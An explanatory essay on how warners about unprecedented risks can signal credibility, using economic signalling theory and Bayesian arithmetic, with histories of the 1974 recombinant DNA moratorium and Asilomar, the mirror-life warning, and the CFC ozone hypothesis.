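# Costly signals of credibility in warnings about unprecedented technological risks

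## What is a costly signal, and why does a warner need one?

A costly signal is an act by which someone who is wrong or insincere loses more than someone who is right and sincere. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how employers and buyers come to trust people they know little about, and biologists and scholars of international relations have their own versions. In technology governance, the idea bears on how anyone can credibly warn of a harm that has never happened.

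A warner is a person or body that publicly says a technology may cause serious harm. The harm is an unprecedented risk if there are no past cases from which to estimate its frequency. A sceptic is an expert or institution that doubts the warning and whose agreement or action the warner seeks. Molecular biologists were warners in 1974, when they asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined in a laboratory from different organisms. In the same year, two chemists argued that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would thin the ozone layer. Public health experts predicted a severe pandemic for years before COVID-19, and since the 2000s a growing number of people have warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

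Any such episode raises three questions: whether sceptics believed the warner, whether the warner was right, and whether anyone acted. The answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others. A government may fully accept a warning and do nothing, and a mistaken warner may get everything they asked for.

### Why these warnings are hard to argue for

Insurers price the risk of house fires by counting past fires. Nobody can do this for a harm that has not yet occurred, and many decision makers treat the lack of precedent as a reason for calm. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, called this reaction "first occurrence syndrome" in a 2017 talk that MIT News covered. Clarke and R. P. Eddy, his co-author on the book *Warnings*, consider it a mistake. One of them argued on Big Think that history consists largely of things that had never happened before, including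 the events of 1066 and 1492.

That is true, but people have also predicted plenty of novel disasters that never happened, and Clarke's evidence can't show how many. In The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke explains that the research grew out of the observation that investigations after a disaster often turn up an expert who saw it coming. A search that starts from disasters will find the accurate warners whom officials ignored, but it will miss everyone who predicted, with equal conviction, a disaster that never happened. A sceptic judging a current warning needs to know how many there were of each.

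Feedback is also slow or absent. A weather forecaster finds out tomorrow whether today's forecast was accurate, and listeners soon learn whom to trust. A warning about a catastrophe thirty years away can't be checked against the outcome until then. If people heed the warning and their precautions prevent the catastrophe, the result looks the same as if the danger had been imaginary.

The warner has no frequency to cite and must rely on an argument instead. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to weigh public warnings of disaster, compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had objected to the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and the paper points out that risk management routinely uses imprecise, contested probabilities that experts derive from qualitative judgement.

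Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identified what is uncomfortable about relying on arguments in this way. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe has really calculated it on the assumption that the argument is watertight. A listener has to allow for a flaw in the theory, a flaw in the model or a slip in the arithmetic:

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument unsound) × P(unsound)

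Their test case was a reassuring estimate, the very low probability of a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The chance of an error in the argument for such an estimate can easily be much larger than the probability the argument gives. The same calculation applies to an alarming estimate. Suppose a warner's argument makes a harm 30% likely, and a sceptic gives the argument a 10% chance of being sound and thinks the harm 1% likely otherwise. The sceptic should then estimate the harm at 3.9%. Their estimates can differ almost eightfold, even if they agree on what the argument implies, because the sceptic trusts it less.

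Most of the audience cannot settle that disagreement by inspecting the argument. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical paper on how laypeople can choose between rival experts, separates the exoteric statements in an expert's case, which an outsider can verify, from the esoteric ones, which an outsider cannot. The conclusion usually depends heavily on esoteric premises, and judging how strongly they support it also takes expertise. An outsider may therefore lack the expert's reasons for the conclusion but still have reasons to think they are good. A costly signal may provide one such reason.

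### Cheap talk

A warner's easiest option is to say that the danger is serious. This is cheap talk, a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. Farrell and Rabin (1996) show in *Cheap Talk* that such statements can still carry information. They imagine a firm that wants to give a new employee, Sally, a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and miserable in one above it, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can ask her. If she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way, and the firm learns nothing from the claim.

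Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, solved the case where the two sides' interests are partly aligned. A sender who knows some quantity reports on it to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender would like the receiver to believe the quantity is somewhat higher than it is. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the sender divides the possible values into bands and reports only which band holds the true one. Farrell and Rabin explain that this is stable because the sender can exaggerate only by claiming a higher band, which would overstate the quantity by more than the sender wants. The further apart the two sides' interests are, the wider the bands become.

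Warners often occupy this middle ground. A scientist who cares more about safety than a minister does has a motive to nudge an estimate of the risk upwards, even if both want to avoid the disaster. A minister who knows this will take "one chance in five" to mean only that the scientist is worried. Every game of this type also has what Farrell and Rabin call a babbling equilibrium, in which the listener ignores all talk and the speaker, knowing this, has no reason to choose words with care. They think this equilibrium is absurd when speaker and listener share a language and an interest in the truth, but it is less absurd when the sceptic has come to think that the warner would sound the alarm whatever the facts. The model also assumes that the sender knows the truth, while a warner has only an opinion.

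### Spence's model and the separating condition

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, looked for acts that could convey what talk cannot. An employer cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be, but can see some of the applicant's other attributes. Spence uses "indices" for attributes that applicants cannot change and "signals" for those they can change at a cost, such as education.

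In Spence's worked example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Each unit of education costs less productive workers 1 and more productive workers 1/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers get no education if 2 − y* is less than 1, so y* must be greater than 1. More productive workers get y* units if 2 − y*/2 is greater than 1, so y* must be less than 2. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even if the education teaches them nothing. This works only because education costs the more productive workers less, since with equal costs everyone would make the same choice.

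A warner can take the applicant's place in this model. The signal separates warners who are right from those who are wrong if the gain from being believed is more than the signal costs a warner who is right but less than it costs one who is wrong. For example, being believed might be worth 8 to the warner, in influence or in harm averted, and the signal might be a detailed public prediction. Preparing the prediction costs any warner 2. A warner who is wrong also loses standing and takes the blame for a false alarm, which brings the total cost to 12. Sending the signal therefore leaves a warner who is right 6 ahead and one who is wrong 4 behind. If warners know which kind they are, only those who are right send it, and the sceptic can believe whoever does.

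Suppose the warner makes a sacrifice instead of a prediction, and the sacrifice costs 7 whether the warner is right or wrong. Both kinds of warner now gain 1 by making it, so both do. If the cost rises to 9, neither does. A sacrifice that costs both the same amount can't distinguish them, however large it is.

Biologists have had the same argument about animals. Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle held that a signal such as the peacock's tail is honest because it is costly. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved that an honest signal can be stable even if it costs the honest sender nothing or benefits them. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, argue that the potential cost of cheating keeps signallers honest. In the warner's case, that is the cost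 of 12 to a dishonest warner, and the honest warner's cost of 2 could be zero.

Mistaken warners seldom know they are mistaken. If p is the warner's confidence in the warning, the expected cost of the signal is 2p + 12(1 − p), which is below 8 whenever p is above 0.4. So anyone who is more than 40% sure will send it, including people who are very sure and wrong. When it is sent, the signal shows that the warner is confident, and it is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that confident people in that field tend to be right. Raising the penalty for error from 12 to 62 lifts the threshold to 90%, which deters people who are half-convinced but not fanatics.

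Sincere and insincere warners may differ in what they gain from being believed, as well as in their costs. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They find that up-front spending is a poor way to do it, because an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from calming its rivals. It wins the time to overpower them, so it will match whatever the restrained state spends. Similarly, a penalty of 12 would not stop an insincere warner who stood to gain 15.

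Spence's employers can also learn from results in a way that a warner's audience cannot. They hire people, watch them work, and revise their beliefs about which signals go with good performance. Spence defines equilibrium as a state in which the results of hiring keep confirming the beliefs that led to it. With an unprecedented risk, the audience has no past outcomes to check its beliefs against, so sceptics may go for decades with false beliefs about what a reliable warner looks like.

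### How far a signal should move a sceptic

A sceptic can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to calculate exactly how much a piece of evidence should change the odds that a warning is true. The sceptic multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the warning is true than if it is false.

A sceptic who thinks a harm is 5% likely gives it odds of 1 to 19. An ordinary public warning might have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, meaning that people are 1.5 times as likely to issue one when the danger is real as when it is imaginary. Such a warning would raise the sceptic's odds to 1.5 to 19, or about 7%. Evidence with a ratio of 10 would instead raise them to 10 to 19, or about 34%. The sceptic would need evidence with a ratio of 19 to think the harm as likely as not.

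A second warning with a ratio of 1.5 raises the 7% to about 11% if the second warner reached the view independently, but leaves it at 7% if the second warner is repeating the first. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers adopt whatever the guru believes. An outsider should not find the guru's views more credible because the guru has many followers.

A warner may object that 7% is enough to act on if the harm is vast. Belief and action do have different thresholds, but a sceptic will worry that any sufficiently alarming claim could then block any technology, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This helps only if there is some reason to believe those probabilities, which are themselves cheap talk until something supports them.

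People's intuitions differ most from the arithmetic when a warner makes a personal sacrifice. Sincerity is whether the warner believes the warning, and accuracy is whether the warning is correct. Suppose half of all sincere warners would resign from a well-paid job. Those who are mistaken hold the same belief as those who are right, so they are just as likely to resign. The likelihood ratio on accuracy is therefore 0.5 divided by 0.5, which is 1, and the sceptic's probability that the warning is correct stays at 5%. If the sacrifice were so painful that only one sincere warner in a hundred would make it, the ratio would be 0.01 divided by 0.01, which is also 1.

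The ratio can rise a little above 1 if the sceptic suspected bad faith and if bad faith is more common when there is no danger. Suppose 80% of the people who issue a certain kind of warning are sincere when the danger is real, and 60% when it is not. Half of the sincere warners would resign, and 1% of the insincere ones. A resignation is fifty times as likely from a sincere warner as from an insincere one, but as evidence of the danger its ratio is only 0.402 to 0.304, or about 1.3, which moves the sceptic from 5% to 6.5%. No sacrifice could push the ratio above 80 to 60, which is its value when the sceptic is certain that the warner is sincere. Spence allowed for such cases in a footnote, which says that a signal can be informative for one type of job and useless for another if its cost varies with one ability and not with the other. Real audiences may respond quite differently, and experiments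 would be needed to find out.

### Four ways to pay, and what they signal

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied costly signals to AI. It defines them as statements or actions that will bring the sender a political, reputational or monetary loss if they break a promise or fail to carry out a threat. The report lists four mechanisms. Two, tying hands and sunk costs, were already standard in international relations. Quek (2020) derived the other two in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* by distinguishing whether a cost is incurred now or later, and whether it depends on what the sender does next.

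| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only for breaking the commitment | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Licensing and registration rules; large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems; tools to account for chips in data centres |
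| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: the sender can offset the cost by following through | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, who read that one country had threatened another with war over a piece of territory and then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely it was to carry out the threat. Each person saw a threat that had cost the sender 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For sunk costs the average ratings were 3.42, 2.99 and 4.27, so a small cost did no better than none, but a large one raised credibility. Tying hands and installment costs gave the same pattern. Only reducible costs raised credibility at every step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95. The comparison between mechanisms is rough because the four threats with no cost differed only in wording, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Still, the results are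 some evidence that small costs usually add no credibility, and that people notice when a sender can recover a cost only by following through.

The four mechanisms signal the sender's intentions, such as whether a state will fight or a company will test its models, and the sender can make the signal true by following through. A warner makes a claim about the world, which commitment cannot make true. For a warning, the mechanisms therefore have to depend on how events turn out instead of on what the sender later does. Tying hands becomes staking a reputation on a dated prediction, and a reducible cost becomes a deposit that the warner gets back if the prediction comes true. A warner who is wrong loses more in both cases. Sunk costs, such as a resignation, and installment costs, such as years of lower pay, fall equally on warners who are right and those who are wrong, so they give the ratio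 of 1.

Even the two useful signals have a weakness when the harm is unprecedented. A bet on a catastrophe may not be settled for decades, and a severe enough catastrophe may leave nobody to collect. A warner who wants to stake something has to choose a nearer event, such as the result of an experiment or an intermediate forecast.

### Evidence that an audience can check for itself

Some evidence can be assessed without judging the warner. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most economic models of communication involve either cheap talk or verifiable disclosure, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. A measurement that others can repeat is a form of verifiable disclosure. If a scientist reports that a modified microbe survives outside the laboratory, and any competent laboratory can run the same test, the scientist's character and financial interests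 do not matter, nor does how much time or money the work took. An afternoon's experiment whose result is ten times as likely if the warning is true (a likelihood ratio of 10) is better evidence than a career sacrifice that is equally likely either way (a ratio of 1).

Checkable evidence can also be a costly signal. A warner who invites others to test a claim will lose credibility if it fails, so the invitation gives even people who could not run the test some reason to believe the warner. In the talk that MIT News reported, Clarke described accurate warners as people who hand their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong. A sceptic may still worry about what the warner leaves out. A rule against lying does not require the warner to publish experiments that found nothing, and a technical demonstration usually shows only one part of a feared mechanism at work, with the rest supported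 by argument.

How much anyone can check depends on who they are. Specialists in the warner's own field can test the esoteric premises and use their own knowledge of the subject to judge a colleague's reliability. Scientists in neighbouring fields can assess the methods and statistics but take much else on trust. Firms often employ the right specialists and also have a financial stake in the answer. Governments usually cannot judge the claims themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe, a skill that the Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* calls social expertise. The questions it recommends to policy makers are close to the five sources of evidence on Goldman's list: the quality of the arguments, the number of experts on each side, appraisals and credentials from other experts, the experts' interests, and their track records. The public can ask the same questions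 but has less time and less access to the evidence.

Clarke says that an official who hears a warning asks which other experts agree with it. The question is reasonable, and the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* entry on *Cheap Talk* includes consulting additional experts among its remedies for biased advice. But it works badly for whoever sees a danger first. When Robert Ford, the US ambassador to Syria, warned of the rise of Islamic State, his analysis went to Israel, Jordan and other trusted allies with long experience of the region. According to the account on Big Think, none of them saw the threat.

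## How did biologists win a halt to recombinant DNA research?

The molecular biologists who called for a halt in 1974 had an easier audience than most people who warn of new risks, because they had to persuade fellow specialists who could follow every step of the argument. But they had almost no evidence that anything would go wrong, and they were asking colleagues to postpone some of the most exciting experiments in biology.

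### From one experiment to a moratorium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, led a group that was learning to join bacterial DNA to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student, intended to copy the hybrid inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a 31-year-old microbiologist who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Pollack pointed out that SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and that Berg's group meant to put it into a bacterium that grows inside people.

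Nobody had shown that such a bacterium could cause cancer in people, and what evidence there was suggested otherwise. Some batches of early polio vaccine had contained SV40, but by January 1973 the available data on several million recipients suggested no change in cancer rates.

According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted other scientists, including the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg, and suspended the work late in 1971. Mertz, who had wider misgivings about genetic engineering, dropped the project too. In 1972 she helped find a much simpler way to join DNA and used it to make an SV40 hybrid. She might have become the first person to clone a gene if she had put that hybrid into bacteria, but she destroyed it in an autoclave. By the autumn of 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer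 of the University of California, San Francisco, had cloned bacterial genes and then, with the help of another of Berg's students, frog genes. Cohen and Boyer got the credit for being first and, later, the patents.

Boyer described the new method in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal research meetings. Two researchers there asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for time to discuss the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour, those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, and Singer and Söll published the request in *Science*. The participants gave up almost nothing by asking for a committee. Boyer's result was strong evidence that almost anyone could soon combine DNA from unrelated organisms, but no evidence that the combinations would do harm.

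The ease of the method worried Berg. Scientists kept calling to ask for materials, and when Berg asked about the risks of what they were planning, he found they had not thought about them, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

The academy put Berg in charge of its committee, which met in April 1974 and published its appeal in July with eleven signatories. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to other viral DNA or to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research,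 to appoint an advisory group, and proposed an international meeting early in 1975. It admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never be done.

This time the scientists who issued the warning gave up some of their own research. David Baltimore, one of the signatories, set aside polio studies that used the technique. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had not signed, but he replied with a 16-page memorandum promising to stop experiments of the first type that were already under way. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall that everyone observed the moratorium, although many scientists disliked it. They are not neutral, but Grace (2015) also describes compliance as universal in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study meant for comparison with preparations for advanced AI.

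### Asilomar and the NIH rules

The promised meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 molecular biologists attended, as did 16 journalists who had agreed to file no stories until it ended. The scientists had little more data than they'd had the previous July. Two British researchers presented evidence that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for anyone to reflect on such points. Much of the remaining discussion was an exchange of scenarios, because the scientists had agreed not to do the experiments that could have measured the hazard.

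Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, championed the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. People who disagreed about the danger could agree on this precaution, since it would lower the risk whatever its size.

On the last morning, the organisers presented a statement they had written overnight. It proposed that research resume under safeguards that grew stricter with the estimated hazard, and that scientists continue to defer the most dangerous experiments. A large majority voted for it, with four or five people against.

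James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter, but at Asilomar he demanded an end to the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Singer immediately asked what had changed in six months. Watson complained that nobody could even measure the risks, and he later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Cohen, another signatory, refused to support a statement without seeing its exact wording. Lederberg, whom Berg had consulted in 1971, feared that the recommendations would harden into law.

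The vote may overstate how many people agreed. Grace reports that Henry Bourne, who wrote a book about the period and relied on Cohen and Boyer, claimed the atmosphere made some participants afraid to vote as they believed. Pressure also came from the other side. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, held out for stricter rules on animal viruses, and the activist group Science for the People wanted the moratorium to last until the public had a say.

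An NIH committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding, and NIH issued full guidelines in mid-1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the two containment levels, physical and biological, that the guidelines set for each experiment. The physical levels ran from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out). Among the biological levels, EK1 meant ordinary K-12, while EK2 required a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals. The restraint had been voluntary but was now a condition of NIH funding, and many scientists had to wait for scarce high-containment laboratories.

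### Why did colleagues comply?

Participants and historians attribute the halt to the signatories' eminence, their decision to stop their own work, and fear of legislation and lawsuits. The order of events helps separate these explanations.

Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy whom Grace quotes, wrote that the list of signatories "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology". The list looks more impressive in hindsight, since only Watson had a Nobel Prize in July 1974, and Baltimore, Berg and Daniel Nathans won theirs later. But the signatories were already leaders of the field, and they had the academy's endorsement. Their eminence probably explains why laboratories in other countries took notice of a letter from eleven Americans. It doesn't explain how the concern reached those eleven, since Pollack was a junior scientist when he changed Berg's mind, or why the moratorium held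 after Watson, the most famous signatory, had turned against it.

The signatories were also stopping experiments that they wanted to do themselves. Berg would lose the same months of work whether SV40 hybrids were deadly or harmless, so by the reasoning of Spence's model, his sacrifice was weak evidence of danger. But it did remove the obvious suspicion, in such a competitive field, that the signatories were asking rivals to stop so that they could get ahead. Because Cohen and Boyer had signed, scientists who complied knew that the leading researchers had stopped as well.

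Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that their colleagues tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained the danger away if his own work had been at stake. Scientists with that bias who still call their own experiments hazardous have presumably found the argument hard to dismiss. This is another reason to take them seriously, and it should raise the likelihood ratio somewhat above 1.

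The sacrifice was limited, though. The committee kept the list of deferred experiments short, partly so that colleagues would accept it, and a meeting that could end the pause was only months away. In November 1974, while the moratorium was in force, Stanford filed for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique.

Fear of lawsuits came too late to explain the moratorium, which was already seven months old when the lawyers spoke at Asilomar on the evening of 26 February 1975. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained negligence and strict liability to the scientists and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over their research. "They put the fear of God into the audience," Berg said later. The meeting had been close to deadlock, but it reached agreement the next morning.

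Participants had feared legislation for longer, but they disagreed about whether written rules would prevent it. Many hoped that strict rules of their own would keep politicians out, while Lederberg opposed written rules because politicians might enact them. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, though none became law. NIH's control of funding is a simpler explanation for why academic laboratories obeyed from 1975 onwards. Companies had no such obligation, but Grace finds that they also followed the guidelines, and more rigorously than most universities.

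The remaining explanations for the moratorium itself are the signatories' standing and their own restraint. We can only guess how much each contributed, because both came from the same eleven people.

### How evidence relaxed the rules

NIH had written the guidelines so that it could amend them as researchers learned more. In 1977 scientists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that there was no serious risk of K-12 turning into a dangerous gut pathogen. In a draft update to the 1974 letter, written in February 1978, Berg counted more than 250 studies with no sign of harm to people or the environment. He never published the update, because the push for legislation was already fading. NIH loosened the rules at the end of that year, especially for experiments with *E. coli*.

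Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH set out to test the mechanism that Pollack feared, which a run of experiments without an accident doesn't do, however reassuring it is. They needed a tumour virus they could detect if even a little escaped from the bacteria, so they chose polyoma, which infects mice very easily. Their team put the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection, and found no infection in the main tests.

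That result is hard to interpret without knowing how infectious the viral DNA is by itself. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), a companion study with Rowe and Martin among its authors, measured this. Bare DNA injected into mice was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus at starting an infection, but its average infective dose was still only between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate micrograms of it stayed healthy, even though one microgram amounts to at least a thousand infective doses by injection. A laboratory worker who accidentally swallowed viral DNA would therefore run far less risk than one who injected it, and the bacteria had not increased the risk.

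This technical demonstration counted against the warning, and any laboratory with suitable facilities could repeat it. It covered only one virus in one host and did not address the concerns about toxins and antibiotic resistance. It was published in 1979, after NIH had begun to relax the rules, so it can't fully explain the change. It was most relevant to viral DNA, and The Scientist dates the end of the moratorium on cloning viral cancer genes to the same year. In January 1980 NIH moved nearly all recombinant DNA experiments to its lowest level of concern.

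### Were the warners wrong?

In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that scientists had carried out millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a documented hazard to public health. They conceded that the colleagues who had seen no risk had been right. Grace judges the dangers "close to non-existent". Going by the outcome, the 1974 warning was a false alarm, in the sense that it led to action against a harm that never occurred.

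However, many of the people who wanted precautions thought harm was unlikely. Suppose a signatory put the chance that the technique was seriously dangerous at 5%, and a critic put it at 0.1%. The safe outcome then favours the critic by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05 (99.9% divided by 95%), which is far too little to show whose judgement was better.

Scientists still disagree about whether those who gave the warning should have known better. In 1974 nobody knew how bacteria would handle animal genes, or that DNA often moves between species in nature. The letter asked for a short pause in a few kinds of experiment and a meeting to review them, which seems reasonable given how little was known. The strict rules that followed are harder to defend, because the data on polio vaccine recipients had been available since 1973 and the participants at Asilomar had the British evidence on K-12.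 No meeting drew the reassuring conclusion until 1977, and NIH did not act on it until the end of 1978. Berg, who spent much of that time fighting off legislation, called the experience "nightmarish and disastrous" in a letter to a senator.

### Mirror life

In December 2024 biologists issued a similar warning about mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things build their DNA and proteins almost entirely from one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems identify microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium. In *Science*, 38 scientists (figure from CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) argued that nobody should create such organisms unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. Some of them had worked towards mirror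 cells themselves, and one, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up that line of research.

Their colleagues seem to have accepted the warning quickly. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" with the view in the title. In February 2025, 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to mark the anniversary of the 1975 conference. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, lists mirror microbes among the urgent issues of the moment.

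Turning agreement into rules has been slower. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reported that scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions in June 2026. Ireland wrote a month later that prevention was proving harder than one might expect. Individual mirror molecules could lead to better medicines, so researchers have to decide how close to a whole organism anyone should get. In October, Kommersant's *Опасность зеркальной жизни?* (2026) reported another appeal from scientists not to make mirror bacteria. In November, Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, described a possible way to detect mirror organisms, which nobody has yet built.

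The mirror life warning began much as the 1974 warning did. Specialists warned about their own field, based on an argument about something that had never happened, and some of them stopped work they had wanted to do. But Berg's colleagues could have done the forbidden experiments within weeks, so their compliance tested the warning's influence. No laboratory can make a mirror bacterium today, so most biologists give up nothing by agreeing not to. The request is also much larger, because the 1974 letter proposed a pause with a review only months away, while the mirror life authors want an indefinite halt.

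Evidence is also less likely to settle whether mirror bacteria are dangerous. Rowe and Martin could test their hazard safely because polyoma was already a common mouse virus. Researchers can study parts of a mirror bacterium, for example by checking whether immune cells react to mirror proteins. But the experiment that could prove the authors right, feeding a mirror bacterium to a mouse, would require making one, which is what they most want to prevent.

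## What turned the ozone warning into a treaty?

Paul Berg and his co-signatories could pause recombinant DNA research by stopping their own experiments and persuading their colleagues to do the same. The two chemists who published a warning about the ozone layer the same summer neither made nor used the chemicals that worried them, so they had to convince consumers and governments. They faced resistance from an industry that, by one company's estimate, added more than $8 billion a year to the US economy.

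### The 1974 hypothesis

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers valued them because they do not burn or poison people and rarely react with other chemicals. The British scientist James Lovelock had found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air, and Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know where they would end up. Rain would not wash them out, because they hardly dissolve in water, and no known process in the lower atmosphere would destroy them quickly. They would drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light, at altitudes of 20 to 40 kilometres, would split them and release chlorine atoms.

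Each chlorine atom would then start a cycle of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃) and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then loses that atom to a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine to react with more ozone. Because chlorine is a catalyst, one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Eventually it reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, which is harmless to ozone, but a reaction with hydroxyl (OH) can release the chlorine again. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that damages DNA, so a thinner ozone layer would cause more skin cancer.

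Molina and Rowland estimated that CFC molecules last for 40 to 150 years. Even if emissions stayed constant, the concentration would rise to between 10 and 30 times its level at the time. Any damage would keep getting worse for some time after emissions fell, because CFCs already in the lower atmosphere would still be rising into the stratosphere. They calculated that CFCs had so far destroyed about 1% of the ozone layer and would eventually destroy 15% or 20% if releases continued at the same rate. They admitted that their calculations covered only gases, and that almost nothing was known about how chlorine might react on particles in the stratosphere.

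### Insults, boycotts and the aerosol ban

Molina and Rowland held a press conference with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and called for a boycott and a ban on CFC spray cans. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), CFC manufacturers then took out full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and companies tried to blacklist academics who used their research to argue for regulation. It also reports that the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested the two chemists were Soviet agents. The chairman of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, called the theory "a science fiction tale", according to a Greenpeace case study titled *Du Pont*. Neither account is neutral, since Andersen and his co-authors worked for the ozone treaty for much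 of their careers and Greenpeace campaigned against DuPont.

Few scientists publicly supported the warning, but other researchers cited the 1974 paper 67 times in 1975, so specialists evidently thought it worth testing. The abuse that Molina and Rowland suffered was not evidence that they were right.

American consumers, companies and regulators acted well before the science was settled, when nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs as propellants, and other companies followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols. In 1978 federal agencies banned all non-essential uses of CFCs in food, drug and cosmetic products, but almost every American company had already switched by then.

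Banning CFC spray cans probably needed so little proof because it was cheap. Spray cans accounted for about half of the world's emissions of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the harm each substance does, but other propellants cost less, and people could also buy roll-on deodorant. Canada and Sweden passed bans too, but most of Europe kept using CFC aerosols. Refrigerators were harder to give up in every country.

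### A shrinking forecast

The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer, and in 1979 it raised the figure to 16.5%. The estimates then fell because chemists remeasured several reactions that use up hydroxyl and found that they ran faster than the models assumed. With less hydroxyl in the stratosphere, more chlorine would stay bound in hydrogen chloride. By 1981 the models predicted a loss of 5–7%. The academy's 1982 report estimated 5–9%, and a later update lowered this to 2–4%.

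A sceptic could fairly conclude that the models were unreliable, but that was a reason to distrust low estimates as well as high ones. Some of the new reaction rates lay well outside the margins of error in the 1979 report. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg later warned about this kind of hidden flaw.

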